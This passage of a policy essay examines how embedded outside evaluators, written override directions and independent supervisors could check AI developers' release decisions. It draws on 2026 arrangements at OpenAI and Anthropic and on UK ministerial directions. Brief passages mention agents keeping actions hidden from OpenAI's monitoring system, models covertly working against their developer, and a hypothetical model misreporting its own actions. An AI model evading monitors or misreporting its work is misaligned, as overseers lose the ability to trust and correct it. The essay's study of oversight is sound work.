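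| No promise, but a contract halves the chance of losing access | 5 − 4 = 1 | 0 | Speaks |
| No promise, but a 50% chance that a rival exposes its silence, which would cost it 10 | −3 | −5 | Speaks |

Rival evaluators can also make a refusal less effective, because customers may hardly notice it if the developer can replace the objector with one of them. If this cuts the developer's loss from 15 to 8, it releases a model worth 10 even though it fully believes the evaluator's threat to refuse publicly.

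Nobody knows the real values, but two evaluators have been open about the pressure. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, investigated the Hugging Face attack from inside OpenAI. According to Reuters, they told readers that they had worried about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this had shaped how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. They also changed its tone and emphasis after feedback from OpenAI, though they stood by their findings. These evaluators were considering other people's future access as well as their own. An evaluator that cares about the public may therefore value keeping the developer happy at more than 8, and find it harder to speak out than a selfish one would.

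### From the September pledges to contracts

On 12 September 2026, Amodei promised evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to Anthropic, so that they could report incidents and check whether the company kept its safety commitments. He compared them with the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators are in a weaker position, though, because a bank can't choose or dismiss its supervisor. Amodei also said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Altman matched the pledge on access, and OpenAI said days later that assessors should have "editorial independence".

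The companies asked for something different once negotiations began. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to their rivals. The fear is reasonable, and it is hard to address because facts about how a developer trains a model may be both a trade secret and evidence that the training has gone wrong.

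One remedy under discussion was to bar evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This would protect secrets, but an evaluator that lost its access would have no other developer to work with, which would make its threats less credible.

Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the claim about control did not fit all its discussions, and that evaluators it already knew could decide what to publish. It wanted to approve reports by new evaluators while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it was asking only to remove confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

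That was not true of all OpenAI's agreements with evaluators that year. In June, OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol, as METR disclosed. In July and August, METR and Redwood each sent a researcher to look for weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the two nonprofits had agreed to publish only a broad summary, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions. The evaluators said they expected more transparency next time.

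Under those terms, an evaluator could have promised to publish and broken that promise without anybody finding out, because a summary with an undisclosed omission looks complete.

### What METR can publish about Anthropic

Anthropic gave METR much better terms. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving six METR employees company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessors. They could not see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may publicly question these redactions as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

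Boero (2026) said in the headline of *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic could not silence the six evaluators. That is true of the reports they write while they are there. Amodei's pledge of continuing access also gives them some assurance about the future, but Anthropic made that pledge voluntarily.

Most evaluators at Anthropic do not have METR's rights. The company is setting up three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge in public. METR is in the top tier, with similar publication rights and far more access. SecureBio started in the lowest tier, although it had already published a pilot review of an earlier Anthropic report. Anthropic said it would consider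 giving SecureBio more access and broader publication rights after its next review.

A probation period makes sense for a company letting strangers see its secrets, but it means SecureBio is reviewing the company that will decide on its promotion. If SecureBio values a promotion at 4 and expects a harsh report to prevent it, the promotion has the same effect as fees worth 4 in the table. A promise to publish is then no longer enough if SecureBio would lose 6 by breaking it. In the lowest tier, the promise also means little because SecureBio can't publish without approval.

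METR has already contradicted Anthropic in public. It published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November, after an assessment with extensive access to private data. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended heavily on the missing material. METR agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, a view Anthropic had not accepted.

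Anthropic did not visibly punish METR for this, and METR's opinion of Claude Fable 5.2 appeared in the system card the following week. This is encouraging evidence that an embedded evaluator can disagree with its host. But both could tolerate this disagreement because METR accepted the conclusion Anthropic most needed. A report that the July models were dangerous would have been a much harder test of the arrangement.

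### Apollo's terms at OpenAI

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Transluce tests AI models and studies how they behave, and Goodfire builds tools for examining what happens inside them. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI promised "deep access" to its internal models and systems and linked the work to its commitments under the White House accord.

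Apollo published the most detail about what it may disclose. It will send a team of six for four months and write two public reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but cannot request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. According to Apollo's announcement, quoted by Mowshowitz, Apollo can tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them.

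This right is useful because a conclusion without evidence is easy to dismiss. Suppose Apollo concluded that OpenAI's safeguards would probably miss a model that was working against the company, and OpenAI redacted the test results. OpenAI could then publish a confident reply, and outsiders would have no way to tell who was right. If Apollo adds that the missing results were the main reason for its conclusion, readers at least know the dispute is about evidence OpenAI chose to withhold. In the earlier arithmetic, redactions reduce what the evaluator gains by speaking. If the gain falls from 5 to 1, speaking leaves the evaluator worse off by 7 and silence leaves it worse off by 6, so even an evaluator that had promised to publish would stay silent. The right to explain the redactions restores part of the gain.

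Apollo's terms for using what employees tell it are stricter. It can publish information from those conversations only if it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI confirms it in a formal attestation. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that the company switched off a monitor for a week during training. Apollo can report this if it finds the gap in the logs. If the logs are missing, it has to ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how this limits the report.

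The rule has a sensible purpose, since an engineer may be mistaken or may have misunderstood the question. But the engineer knows that OpenAI will hear about the claim when Apollo asks for confirmation. Apollo can talk only to employees OpenAI has authorised, although it can suggest others, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. The list is short, so OpenAI could often guess who had spoken. The company has already dismissed three researchers in a dispute partly over contact with outside evaluators, so an employee might reasonably decide not to mention the monitor.

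| Arrangement | Who controls publication | What the evaluator can disclose about missing material |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July and August | OpenAI could redact a broad summary | Nothing about individual redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic, October | Anthropic must approve | Whatever Anthropic approves |
| METR at Anthropic, October | METR, after narrow redactions | That Anthropic made redactions, and why METR disputes them |
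| Apollo at OpenAI, November | Apollo, after OpenAI removes confidential information | How redactions and refused attestations limit its conclusions |

OpenAI's other three agreements seem less suited to a public refusal. METR will choose its own priorities in studying OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards), but only with the access and resources the two have agreed on. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was less than METR had proposed, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Transluce may see only the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI approves in advance. Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers but will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thought this looked much like contract work. Goodfire could quit, but nobody expects it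 to give a verdict on a model.

### Complaining from inside

Many safety researchers thought the November agreements fell well short of what Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, one of the researchers OpenAI had dismissed, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

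OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation existed yet and that it expected to "deepen these relationships over time". In its statement to NPR, reproduced in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), it added that evaluators could ask to speak to more employees and could ask the company for statements about things they had learned informally. OpenAI is right that no standards existed, and most organisations would hesitate to give outsiders full access on the first attempt. But Altman had set a standard himself by promising "employee-like access", and evaluators who need permission to talk to most employees don't have that.

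The evaluators then criticised the terms. Apollo had called the pilot an ambitious first step, but it also said the terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI treated the job as covering "one part of one model's training". Transluce said its own pilot didn't offer access comparable to the "employee-level" or "employee-like" standard. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported both statements on 4 December and also quoted researchers at Nightingale, who thought the limits could leave Apollo unable to reach a definitive finding.

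Apollo and Transluce objected publicly but kept working, which in Hirschman's terms is voice without exit. Their statements were not quite public refusals, because neither group had said it would not endorse a particular model or had yet failed to reach a conclusion. Apollo still planned to publish its reports. If it eventually writes that it can't tell whether OpenAI's models work covertly against the company, that will be a public refusal. Readers will know from the December statements that Apollo complained about the limits before it knew the answer, so a developer could less easily dismiss the refusal as an excuse for failing to find anything.

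The complaints also show that an evaluator can criticise OpenAI in public without immediately losing its access. In the arithmetic above, the evaluator loses 8 only if the developer ends its access. If it puts the chance of that at only 50%, speaking leaves it 1 better off on average, even without a promise to publish. It breaks even when the chance is five in eight, about 63%.

OpenAI would have found it unusually hard to expel an evaluator that autumn, though. California had just sued the company over what the state's attorney general called a "loss of control" in the Hugging Face attack and dozens of other incidents, and expelling an evaluator for complaining about restrictions would have proved the evaluator's point. The complaints also did OpenAI little damage, because they were about how it treated evaluators and gave customers no reason to reconsider buying a model. OpenAI can still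 wait until the four months are over and offer the next assessment to someone else.

### Who pays the evaluator

METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. It can afford this policy because donors are giving more. In August it announced about $71 million in commitments raised over six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024, CNBC reported. It still has fewer than 50 full-time staff.

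Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and employees. They have a point, since an evaluator can be financially independent of a company and still have friends and donors in common with its shareholders. METR's November review is some evidence against the suspicion, because it suggested that Anthropic had missed its own warning sign. But critics could answer that METR was still gentle about the overall risk, and a single review can't settle the question.

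Many smaller evaluators can't turn down fees. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked in CNBC's article what would happen to an auditor that published an unfavourable report: "Is my business going to dry up?" Findings can affect an evaluator's income even if the contract doesn't mention them. Suppose a developer pays $1 million for an assessment and hires the same evaluator again 90% of the time after a favourable report, but only 50% of the time after an unfavourable one. An honest refusal then reduces the evaluator's expected income from the next assessment by $400,000, from $900,000 to $500,000. The loss is larger if the developer might hire it for several more assessments.

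In September, evaluators published minimum conditions for their work in an open letter. More than 100 researchers had signed it by 18 September, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and the number later passed 200. The signatories wanted evaluators to control their own findings and to have broad access and protection from retaliation. They also thought an evaluator should not belong to a frontier AI company, have other significant business with one, or accept payment that depended on its findings. The last condition would rule out a bonus for a favourable report but would not obviously cover losing the next contract. Protection from retaliation might cover that loss, if somebody could show that the developer hired another firm in retaliation.

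On the day AFP reported the first hundred signatures, Anthropic announced an agreement that was hard to reconcile with them. Accenture, a large consulting company, would be Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, working through Faculty, Accenture's AI business. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) said each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such work. Anthropic would pay Accenture directly, though it thought pooled or government money should replace this arrangement in the long term.

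Accenture's other business with Anthropic may be a bigger problem than the fees. Even if Accenture received all of Anthropic's $1 billion, that would be $200 million a year, well under 1% of Accenture's annual revenue of about $70 billion. Accenture could survive without that money much more easily than METR could survive without access to frontier models. But Accenture also helps companies and governments deploy AI, and as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* pointed out, it had already announced a joint business group with Anthropic in December 2025. If Faculty refused to endorse a Claude model, it could hurt its parent's sales, even if Anthropic took the refusal well and invited Faculty back.

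Accenture might still protect its reputation by being strict, since it has other clients to keep. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators "are only useful if people can trust what they report". But Anthropic was still working out what Faculty could see and publish, and said in October that its partnerships other than the one with METR were at an early stage, with more limited publication rights. Anthropic's October statement on evaluators barred them from holding shares in the company they assess or depending on it financially or operationally. Accenture probably meets those conditions, but the open letter's condition about other significant business would have ruled it out.

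According to Mowshowitz, the technology publication *The Information* reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. Owners who might sell to a developer have a reason to stay on good terms with it, but Goodfire's reported refusal is better evidence of independence than most evaluators can offer.

Pooled funding would remove some of these pressures. If developers paid into a common fund and an independent body chose the evaluators, an evaluator could publish a harsh report without risking its next fee. But it would still need access, which the fund can't supply. METR doesn't charge the developers it assesses, but its worry about deterring them still affected how it wrote about the Hugging Face attack.

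### Hiring somebody else

A developer that dislikes an evaluator's refusal can often turn to another evaluator. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership* reported that the Accenture agreement is not exclusive on either side, and that Anthropic expects developers to work with several evaluators at once. OpenAI began with four evaluators. Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against leaving oversight to a few organisations.

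Having several evaluators makes it more likely that one of them will notice a fault and speak about it, especially if their assignments overlap. If METR and Apollo both examine whether a model deceives its developer, Apollo can't safely hide what it finds, because METR may later publish the same thing. OpenAI gave its four evaluators mostly different jobs. They can examine more subjects this way, but often nobody else will be able to tell whether an evaluator has left something out.

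Anthropic's tiers give it another advantage if it ever wants to replace METR. A new evaluator would normally start in the lowest tier and need Anthropic's approval to publish, so at least for a while it couldn't refuse in public as METR can. Reporters would certainly notice if METR left, and Anthropic has given no sign of planning this. OpenAI can change an evaluation more quietly. According to Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of an evaluator's team. It could therefore keep out one awkward researcher and still name the researcher's employer in its announcements.

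METR's October proposals would make some of these moves visible. METR wanted developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and to disclose redactions and limits on access. If an evaluator reports what a developer refused to show it, the public can tell whether nobody looked for a fault or the developer prevented anyone from looking. A customer who knows only that METR didn't examine a system can assume that METR was busy, unless METR reports that it asked and the developer refused.

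This works less well when a developer turns to another evaluator that will accept less access. METR can report that it asked to see training records and didn't get them, but the other evaluator never asked and has nothing to report. Evaluators could prevent this by all refusing to work below the same minimum, as the signatories of the September letter seemed to hope. But each would then have a reason to accept less, because the first to do so would see models that the others could not. In November, Apollo and Transluce accepted access that they considered too narrow. They may well have learned more than they would have by refusing, but OpenAI also learned that it could offer less than it had promised and still find evaluators.

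### Should evaluators stay?

Evaluators who stay can get faults repaired. In the summer pilot, METR and Redwood found a way for agents at OpenAI to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had since patched every vulnerability affecting the safeguards it actually used, although the evaluators hadn't checked the repairs. Staying also helped the Hugging Face investigators. They expected to stay two days, pointed out gaps in the data, and ended up with six days over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, so their report would have been much worse if they had left after two days, even though they would have had good reason to complain.

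Publication terms also improved over the year. In June, OpenAI had to approve what METR published about GPT-5.6 Sol. By November, Apollo could describe how OpenAI's redactions had affected its conclusions. Evaluators kept working under poor terms, disclosed at least some of them, and later got better ones. The attack on Hugging Face probably contributed more to this improvement than the evaluators' patience did, but evaluators who had left could not have negotiated the new terms.

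A developer also benefits from an evaluator's presence, even if the evaluator dislikes the arrangement. On the day OpenAI announced its four agreements, it could cite them as part of keeping its White House commitments, before any of the four evaluators had reported anything. People who see METR's name in an announcement may not read the footnote about its narrower access. An evaluator that always stays can become an official dissenter, as the Vietnam doubters did in President Johnson's administration.

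Suppose an evaluator expects to do ten more assessments at a developer, and with good access each has a 20% chance of getting a serious fault repaired. Staying would then lead to two repairs on average, so the evaluator should walk out over a single release only if that would achieve more. It usually would not, since no developer is known to have cancelled a launch over a missing endorsement. But if the developer becomes certain that the evaluator will never leave, it can restrict access and still use the evaluator's name. If the chance of a repair then falls to 5% per assessment, staying would lead to only half a repair on average. Being willing to leave therefore preserves an average of one and a half repairs, even if the evaluator never leaves.

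So staying is usually the better choice, provided that the evaluator has decided beforehand what would make it leave. It should probably leave if it loses the right to describe the limits of its evaluation. An evaluator with poor access still gives readers accurate information if it can openly list what it didn't see. If it can't, people who trust its name will believe it checked things it never saw, and it would do less harm by leaving.

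## Can a rule force every override into the open?

British ministers can override their most senior officials on spending, but usually not in secret. An official who objects must ask for a written order to go ahead, send the order to the auditors and normally publish it. A similar rule at an AI company would let the chief executive release a model over a safety officer's objection, as long as the chief executive approved the release in writing and outsiders were told.

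### How a ministerial direction works

Each UK government department has an accounting officer, usually its top civil servant, who answers personally to Parliament for the department's spending. The June 2025 edition of HM Treasury's *Managing Public Money* sets out four standards for these officers to test significant proposals against. Spending must be within the department's legal powers and budget (regularity), meet high standards of public conduct (propriety), offer good value for public money, and be feasible.

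If a proposal fails a standard, the officer first looks for a way to change it. If the minister wants to go ahead anyway, the officer must ask for a formal written direction and say which standard the proposal fails. A minister who gives the direction orally must promptly confirm it in writing. The officer must then carry it out "without further ado".

The officer also sends the request and the direction to the Treasury, the head of the National Audit Office and two committees of MPs. Both documents go on the government's website unless the public interest requires confidentiality. If they are kept confidential, the same recipients still get them, with an estimate of when the confidentiality can end.

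The order gives the minister the policy, carried out by an official who has stopped arguing, and it protects the official, because formal accountability for the decision moves up to the minister, as Prospect explained. Peter Riddell, then head of the Institute for Government, a think tank, told Civil Service World that officials want the order for when they have to appear before a committee of MPs.

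A direction can't make unlawful spending lawful, and a court can still rule against it. The Treasury, not the minister, appoints the head of each department as its accounting officer, so a minister can't give the job to somebody more agreeable. For the largest projects, officers must also write an assessment against the four standards whether or not they object, so an officer with doubts can't avoid the question by saying nothing. The department publishes a summary of the assessment.

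### How often ministers give directions

Ministers gave 104 directions between 1990 and April 2024, an average of about three a year, but the number varied widely from year to year. The government's default since 2011 has been to publish them, and its online collection, *Ministerial Directions*, records none from 2011 to 2014. Civil Service World's *Ministerial directions shot up amid pandemic, analysis finds* counted seven in 2018, five in 2019 and 19 in 2020. Most of the 2020 directions concerned help for businesses during the pandemic. Alok Sharma, the business secretary, published six of them in June alone, which were needed because his officials doubted that the support schemes would be good value for money.

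These numbers don't show how often officials object. The Institute for Government wrote that ministers who hear such warnings normally choose another option, so those objections never lead to a direction. Some former officials say just mentioning a direction can make a minister reconsider. A count of public disputes leaves out the cases where the objector succeeded, just as it leaves out the AI models that developers fixed before launch.

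The published count may also leave out some overrides. In March 2026 the Treasury declined to tell Parliament whether ministers had given any confidential directions since July 2024, according to Parallel Parliament's *Ministerial Powers* (2026). The committee chairs would know, but the public can't learn even the number. An AI company with a similar exception for confidential overrides could use it for many of its most serious disputes, since an objection about biological weapons or hacking is likely to contain details the company shouldn't publish.

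### Four directions

In 1991, Tim Lankester, the top official at Britain's overseas aid agency, objected to spending £234 million on the Pergau dam in Malaysia because he thought it was a bad use of aid. The foreign secretary, Douglas Hurd, directed him to go ahead. The public learned of the dispute more than two years later through the National Audit Office, and in 1994 the High Court ruled the spending unlawful. A rule requiring prompt publication would have let opponents go to court much earlier.

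In 2015 Patrick McLoughlin, the transport secretary, gave a direction to replace the Pacers, ageing and unpopular trains in the north of England, although his department's calculations showed poor value for money. The Institute for Government's *One direction* doubted that this was a crisis of confidence between officials and ministers, and said most directions are given for legitimate reasons. A minister may reasonably think that the official test leaves out something important, and a chief executive may think the same about a safety test.

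Later that year, Richard Heaton, the top official at the Cabinet Office, objected to a £3 million grant for Kids Company, a children's charity with severe money problems. Two ministers directed him to pay it, and the charity closed about six weeks later. Because the ministers had signed the direction, the MPs who investigated knew who had overruled his objection.

In 2022, Matthew Rycroft, the top official at the Home Office, wrote that he lacked the evidence to conclude that sending asylum seekers to Rwanda would deter enough people to be good value. Priti Patel, the home secretary, directed him in writing to proceed, and the department published both letters within days. The next government said the policy had cost about £700 million, and only four people had gone, all voluntarily. Publishing the objection didn't stop Patel, because the voters she most needed to please wanted the policy.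 An AI company's investors might likewise approve of a chief executive who ignored a published objection.

### A record of who said yes

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI companies record every consequential decision before acting on it. The record would name who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and who made it. It would also state whether the company could still stop or undo the decision, and the company would add the outcome later. An outside supervisor would read the full record. The public would get a summary naming whoever made the decision, including anyone who overrode a warning, but the supervisor would keep the challengers' names confidential.

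This covers much more than a ministerial direction does. It would include earlier choices that shape a release, such as which tests to run and which incidents to class as minor. On 27 June, the responders at OpenAI advised that stopping the suspicious cyber evaluation "was not required". That advice would probably have needed an entry with somebody's name on it.

Rosenbacke and colleagues also want the supervisor's team to have the power to stop a short list of actions, which embedded evaluators lack. The list might include starting a very large training run, releasing a model above a stated capability level, or letting autonomous agents work outside a sealed test environment. The person holding this power would not report to the chief executive. The team would work inside the company but draw its pay from a fund that all participating developers contributed to. It could also take a concern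 to a named senior manager, then to the board and then to an independent body, with a time limit at each step.

A company could start publishing its records on its own, but at first only its critics would enforce the practice. The power to stop a release would need a contract that a court could enforce, and eventually a law. Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that a contract is weakest when it matters most, because a company facing the loss of years of work can withdraw or move the work abroad. They want investors, insurers, customers and cloud providers to make supervision a condition of doing business. The power to stop releases would take effect only once a set number of developers had joined, so that the first company to sign would not be penalised.

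They also describe several ways a company could make the scheme ineffective. It could log a challenge after making the decision, so that it seems to have listened. It could set the capability level that triggers a stop so high that no model reaches it, or keep control over hiring for the supervisor's team. They therefore ask each company to report a stop that it has used or tested in front of an outsider, or to admit that it has done neither.

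The evidence for the proposal is thin. The paper lists fifty older arrangements, from football referees to bank supervisors, but presents them as illustrations, not proof that any would work for AI. Three of the four researchers disclose that they also work on tools for reviewing decisions. One of their comparisons is still useful because it involves no veto. Sweden's Council on Legislation, a panel of senior judges, gives its opinion on a bill before parliament votes. The government can ignore the opinion but publishes it with the bill, so everyone can see when it has done so.

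### Taking a concern to the government

A ministerial direction starts with an internal objection. If no officer objects, an outside evaluator needs another way to reach someone with authority. Charnock and colleagues propose that the evaluator's findings go first to a senior employee responsible for safety, who would be formally accountable for the company's response. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or a similar body. If that failed, the evaluator could send a largely unredacted report to a government body in exceptional cases, such as an imminent danger or a possible breach of the law.

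They recommend taking the first two steps now and adding the third later, because companies may refuse to host evaluators who can report them to the government. The senior employee and the board both belong to the company, so for now a company that didn't want to act could still keep the concern internal.

Evaluators would also publish detailed reports at least quarterly, listing the recommendations the company had not yet dealt with. The company would publish its plans for the recommendations it accepted and its reasons for declining any others. This would work somewhat like a direction, because the company could not reject a recommendation without publicly explaining why.

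But a quarterly report is too slow for a dispute over a single release. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after it began rolling out GPT-6 Astra. Customers might not have read about an objection to the first model until they had moved to the second.

The evaluator's contract, which the company helps to write, would have to make all this enforceable. Charnock and colleagues leave open which concerns are serious enough to go to the board or the government, so a company could agree to every step and then insist on a definition of "serious" that almost nothing meets. An evaluator who visits only occasionally may also not learn until the next visit that the company ignored its last findings.

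### What the law requires

None of the main laws, bills and agreements on frontier AI gives an outside evaluator a veto over a release.

| Rule | What it provides for | What a refusal does to a release |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | A yearly outside audit of compliance, from 2028 | No stated effect |
| California SB 813, in its 2025 form | Optional certificates from private bodies approved by the state | No stated effect, but the developer goes without the certificate's legal protection |
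| California AB 1405, in its 2025 form | A state register of AI auditors | No stated effect |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Published safety rules and reports of serious incidents | No stated effect |
| EU code of practice | Tests by independent external evaluators, with exceptions | The developer must disclose it to the EU's AI Office, which may act |
| White House accord | Internal controls, an outside evaluator and a board committee | No stated effect |

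The Illinois auditor checks whether the developer has met its requirements, including a duty to publish a framework describing how it uses outside assessors. But the auditor might not report a breach until long after the release, when the company could already have replaced the model.

In its 2025 form, SB 813 would have given developers some protection from lawsuits over harm if an approved private body had certified the model. A refused certificate would therefore have raised *L* in the earlier rule without stopping the launch. Under AB 1405, auditors would register with a state agency that also took complaints about them. That would help customers avoid bad auditors, but it wouldn't make developers heed an auditor's findings.

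An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act would have forbidden developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The law that takes effect on 1 January 2027 mainly requires developers to publish safety rules and report incidents to the state. A developer must therefore report a serious incident, but does not have to disclose that one of its officers had predicted it.

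The European Union comes closest to connecting a refusal with somebody who can stop a model. Developers that sign its code of practice agree to have qualified outside evaluators test their riskiest models, and to send the AI Office any available reports from those evaluators. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. But a refusal doesn't automatically trigger such an order, and the public may never see the evaluator's report. The code also excuses developers from outside testing if they can't find a qualified evaluator after looking for one, which could happen more often if evaluators started refusing poor terms.

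The White House accord is voluntary, so the government can't penalise a company that signs it and then ignores its outside evaluator.

A company could make its override rule partly enforceable under existing law by promising in its published safety framework to disclose every override. A secret override would then violate the framework, and California could fine the company. The fine would be small, but a formal finding that the company had hidden a safety officer's objection could do much more damage.

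### One release under a combined rule

Suppose the invented company from the earlier examples adopts a rule that combines these ideas. Every system card must include either the safety officer's signed approval or a written direction from the chief executive. A card with neither shows that the company skipped a step.

On a Monday, the officer refuses to approve a model because it misreported its own actions in six of 200 tests, or 3%, and the company's limit is 1%. She estimates that retraining and retesting will take a month. On Tuesday, she and the product managers discuss launching only to approved customers, but the chief executive wants a full launch.

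On Wednesday, the officer asks for a direction. The chief executive signs one and explains that the six failures were minor and that a competitor is about to launch a similar model. The officer stops resisting and helps prepare the release. The same day, she sends both documents to the board's safety committee, the embedded evaluators and a government office.

The company must now wait a week. During that time, the committee can halt the release, and the evaluators can check whether the officer and the chief executive have described the six failures fairly. If the model is on the outside supervisor's list, the supervisor can stop it too. Nobody stops the release, so the following Wednesday the company launches the model and publishes the officer's reason for objecting, the chief executive's name and reply, and the evaluators' comments. It withholds the test questions because they might help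 somebody misuse the model, and it discloses that it has left them out.

The rule changes what the chief executive should expect to lose. In the earlier example, a month's head start was worth $200 million, and overriding a private objection had an expected cost of $50 million. Suppose that publishing the direction costs $20 million in lost sales and raises the chance of a $1 billion loss from 5% to 15%, because customers and lawyers can now find the warning. The expected loss is then

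$20 million + 0.15 × $1 billion = $170 million.

That alone would not stop a release worth $200 million. But the week's wait uses up about a quarter of the head start, reducing its value to $150 million, so the chief executive accepts the officer's month of retraining. If the competitor's plans make the head start worth $400 million, the wait reduces that to $300 million, and the chief executive overrides the officer in public.

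### Objectors who stay quiet

An officer who knows that the public will read her objection may write a weaker one or none at all. This has probably happened in Britain. The National Audit Office found in 2016 that officials had not asked ministers for directions on several projects despite serious doubts about their value. One was FiReControl, a failed plan to merge England's fire control rooms. Some officials feared that asking would suggest that their relationship with the minister had broken down or that they were trying to block a policy.

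Requiring a signature makes it riskier for the officer not to object. Suppose objecting would do her 4 units of harm by straining her relations with the chief executive, while signing an approval would do her 50 units of harm if the model then caused a disaster. At a 5% chance of disaster, signing does her an average of 2.5 units of harm, so she signs. At 10%, the average is 5 units, so she objects. Without a signature, a disaster might do her only 10 units of harm, an average of 1 unit at the same 10% chance, so she would stay quiet.

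An officer can still word her objection softly. "Some further testing may be desirable" is much easier for a chief executive to override than "the model failed this test". She has less room to be vague if she must name the standard that the release fails, as British officials must. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest keeping challengers' names confidential. This would do little for an officer whose job everybody knows, but it could protect the engineer who first reported the fault.

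Signatures can also make officers too cautious. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of a surgeon who keeps his death rate down by refusing the sickest patients. A safety officer could likewise object to every difficult release and leave the chief executive to take the blame. Rosenbacke and colleagues would have reviewers judge whether the officer and the chief executive dealt honestly with the evidence, not whether the model later caused harm. That would help, though after a disaster few people will be patient enough to judge the decision separately from the harm.

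### When overrides become routine

Directions attract attention in Britain partly because ministers give so few. In Northern Ireland, ministers use them much more often, and gave 51 because of the pandemic alone. MPs, reporters and auditors cannot examine each of 51 directions as closely as they would examine the only one in a year.

An AI company that releases models every few weeks could reach the same point. Suppose it makes 20 releases a year, one of which is seriously flawed, and the chief executive overrides every objection. If the officer objects to two releases, including the flawed one, a customer who reads about an override has a 50% chance of reading about the flawed model. If she objects to ten, the chance is 10%, and customers will soon stop reading about overrides.

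The company could reserve formal directions for releases that break a written limit and record smaller disagreements elsewhere. But then whoever writes the limits decides which overrides the public hears about. An annual count of all objections, including those that led the company to change its plans, would make a sudden fall in formal objections easier to notice. Northern Ireland also requires a second approval for some directions, from the finance minister or the ministers together. An AI company could require a board member to sign after the chief executive, so that repeated overrides would at least take up some of the board's time.

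### An outsider who can stop a release

A supervisor with the power to stop a release doesn't have to rely on publicity, but may stop the wrong models. Suppose 10 of 100 releases are unsound, and the supervisor stops nine of those and nine of the 90 sound ones. If each mistaken stop costs a company a month's head start worth $200 million, the nine mistakes cost $1.8 billion, and the nine correct stops must prevent more than $200 million of harm each, on average, to be worthwhile. If the supervisor can clear a sound model within a week, each mistake costs about $50 million, and the correct stops need to prevent only a quarter as much harm.

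Rosenbacke and colleagues would therefore keep emergency stops short, let only the independent body extend them, and give the company a fast appeal. This would protect companies from an overcautious supervisor. But a dangerous model might need more than a week of study, and the independent body would then have to be willing to extend the stop on incomplete evidence.

A captured supervisor would instead be too lenient. The people best qualified to supervise an AI developer have often worked for one, or may want to later. A supervisor can also fail to act without being corrupt. Switzerland's financial regulator worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest one, before the bank collapsed in March 2023. Fixed terms and a waiting period before supervisors could take a job at the developer would reduce the temptation to be lenient. Rosenbacke and colleagues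 would also require supervisors to record decisions not to intervene and have someone review those decisions. A supervisor who let a release go ahead over an officer's objection would then have to explain that choice, just as the chief executive would.
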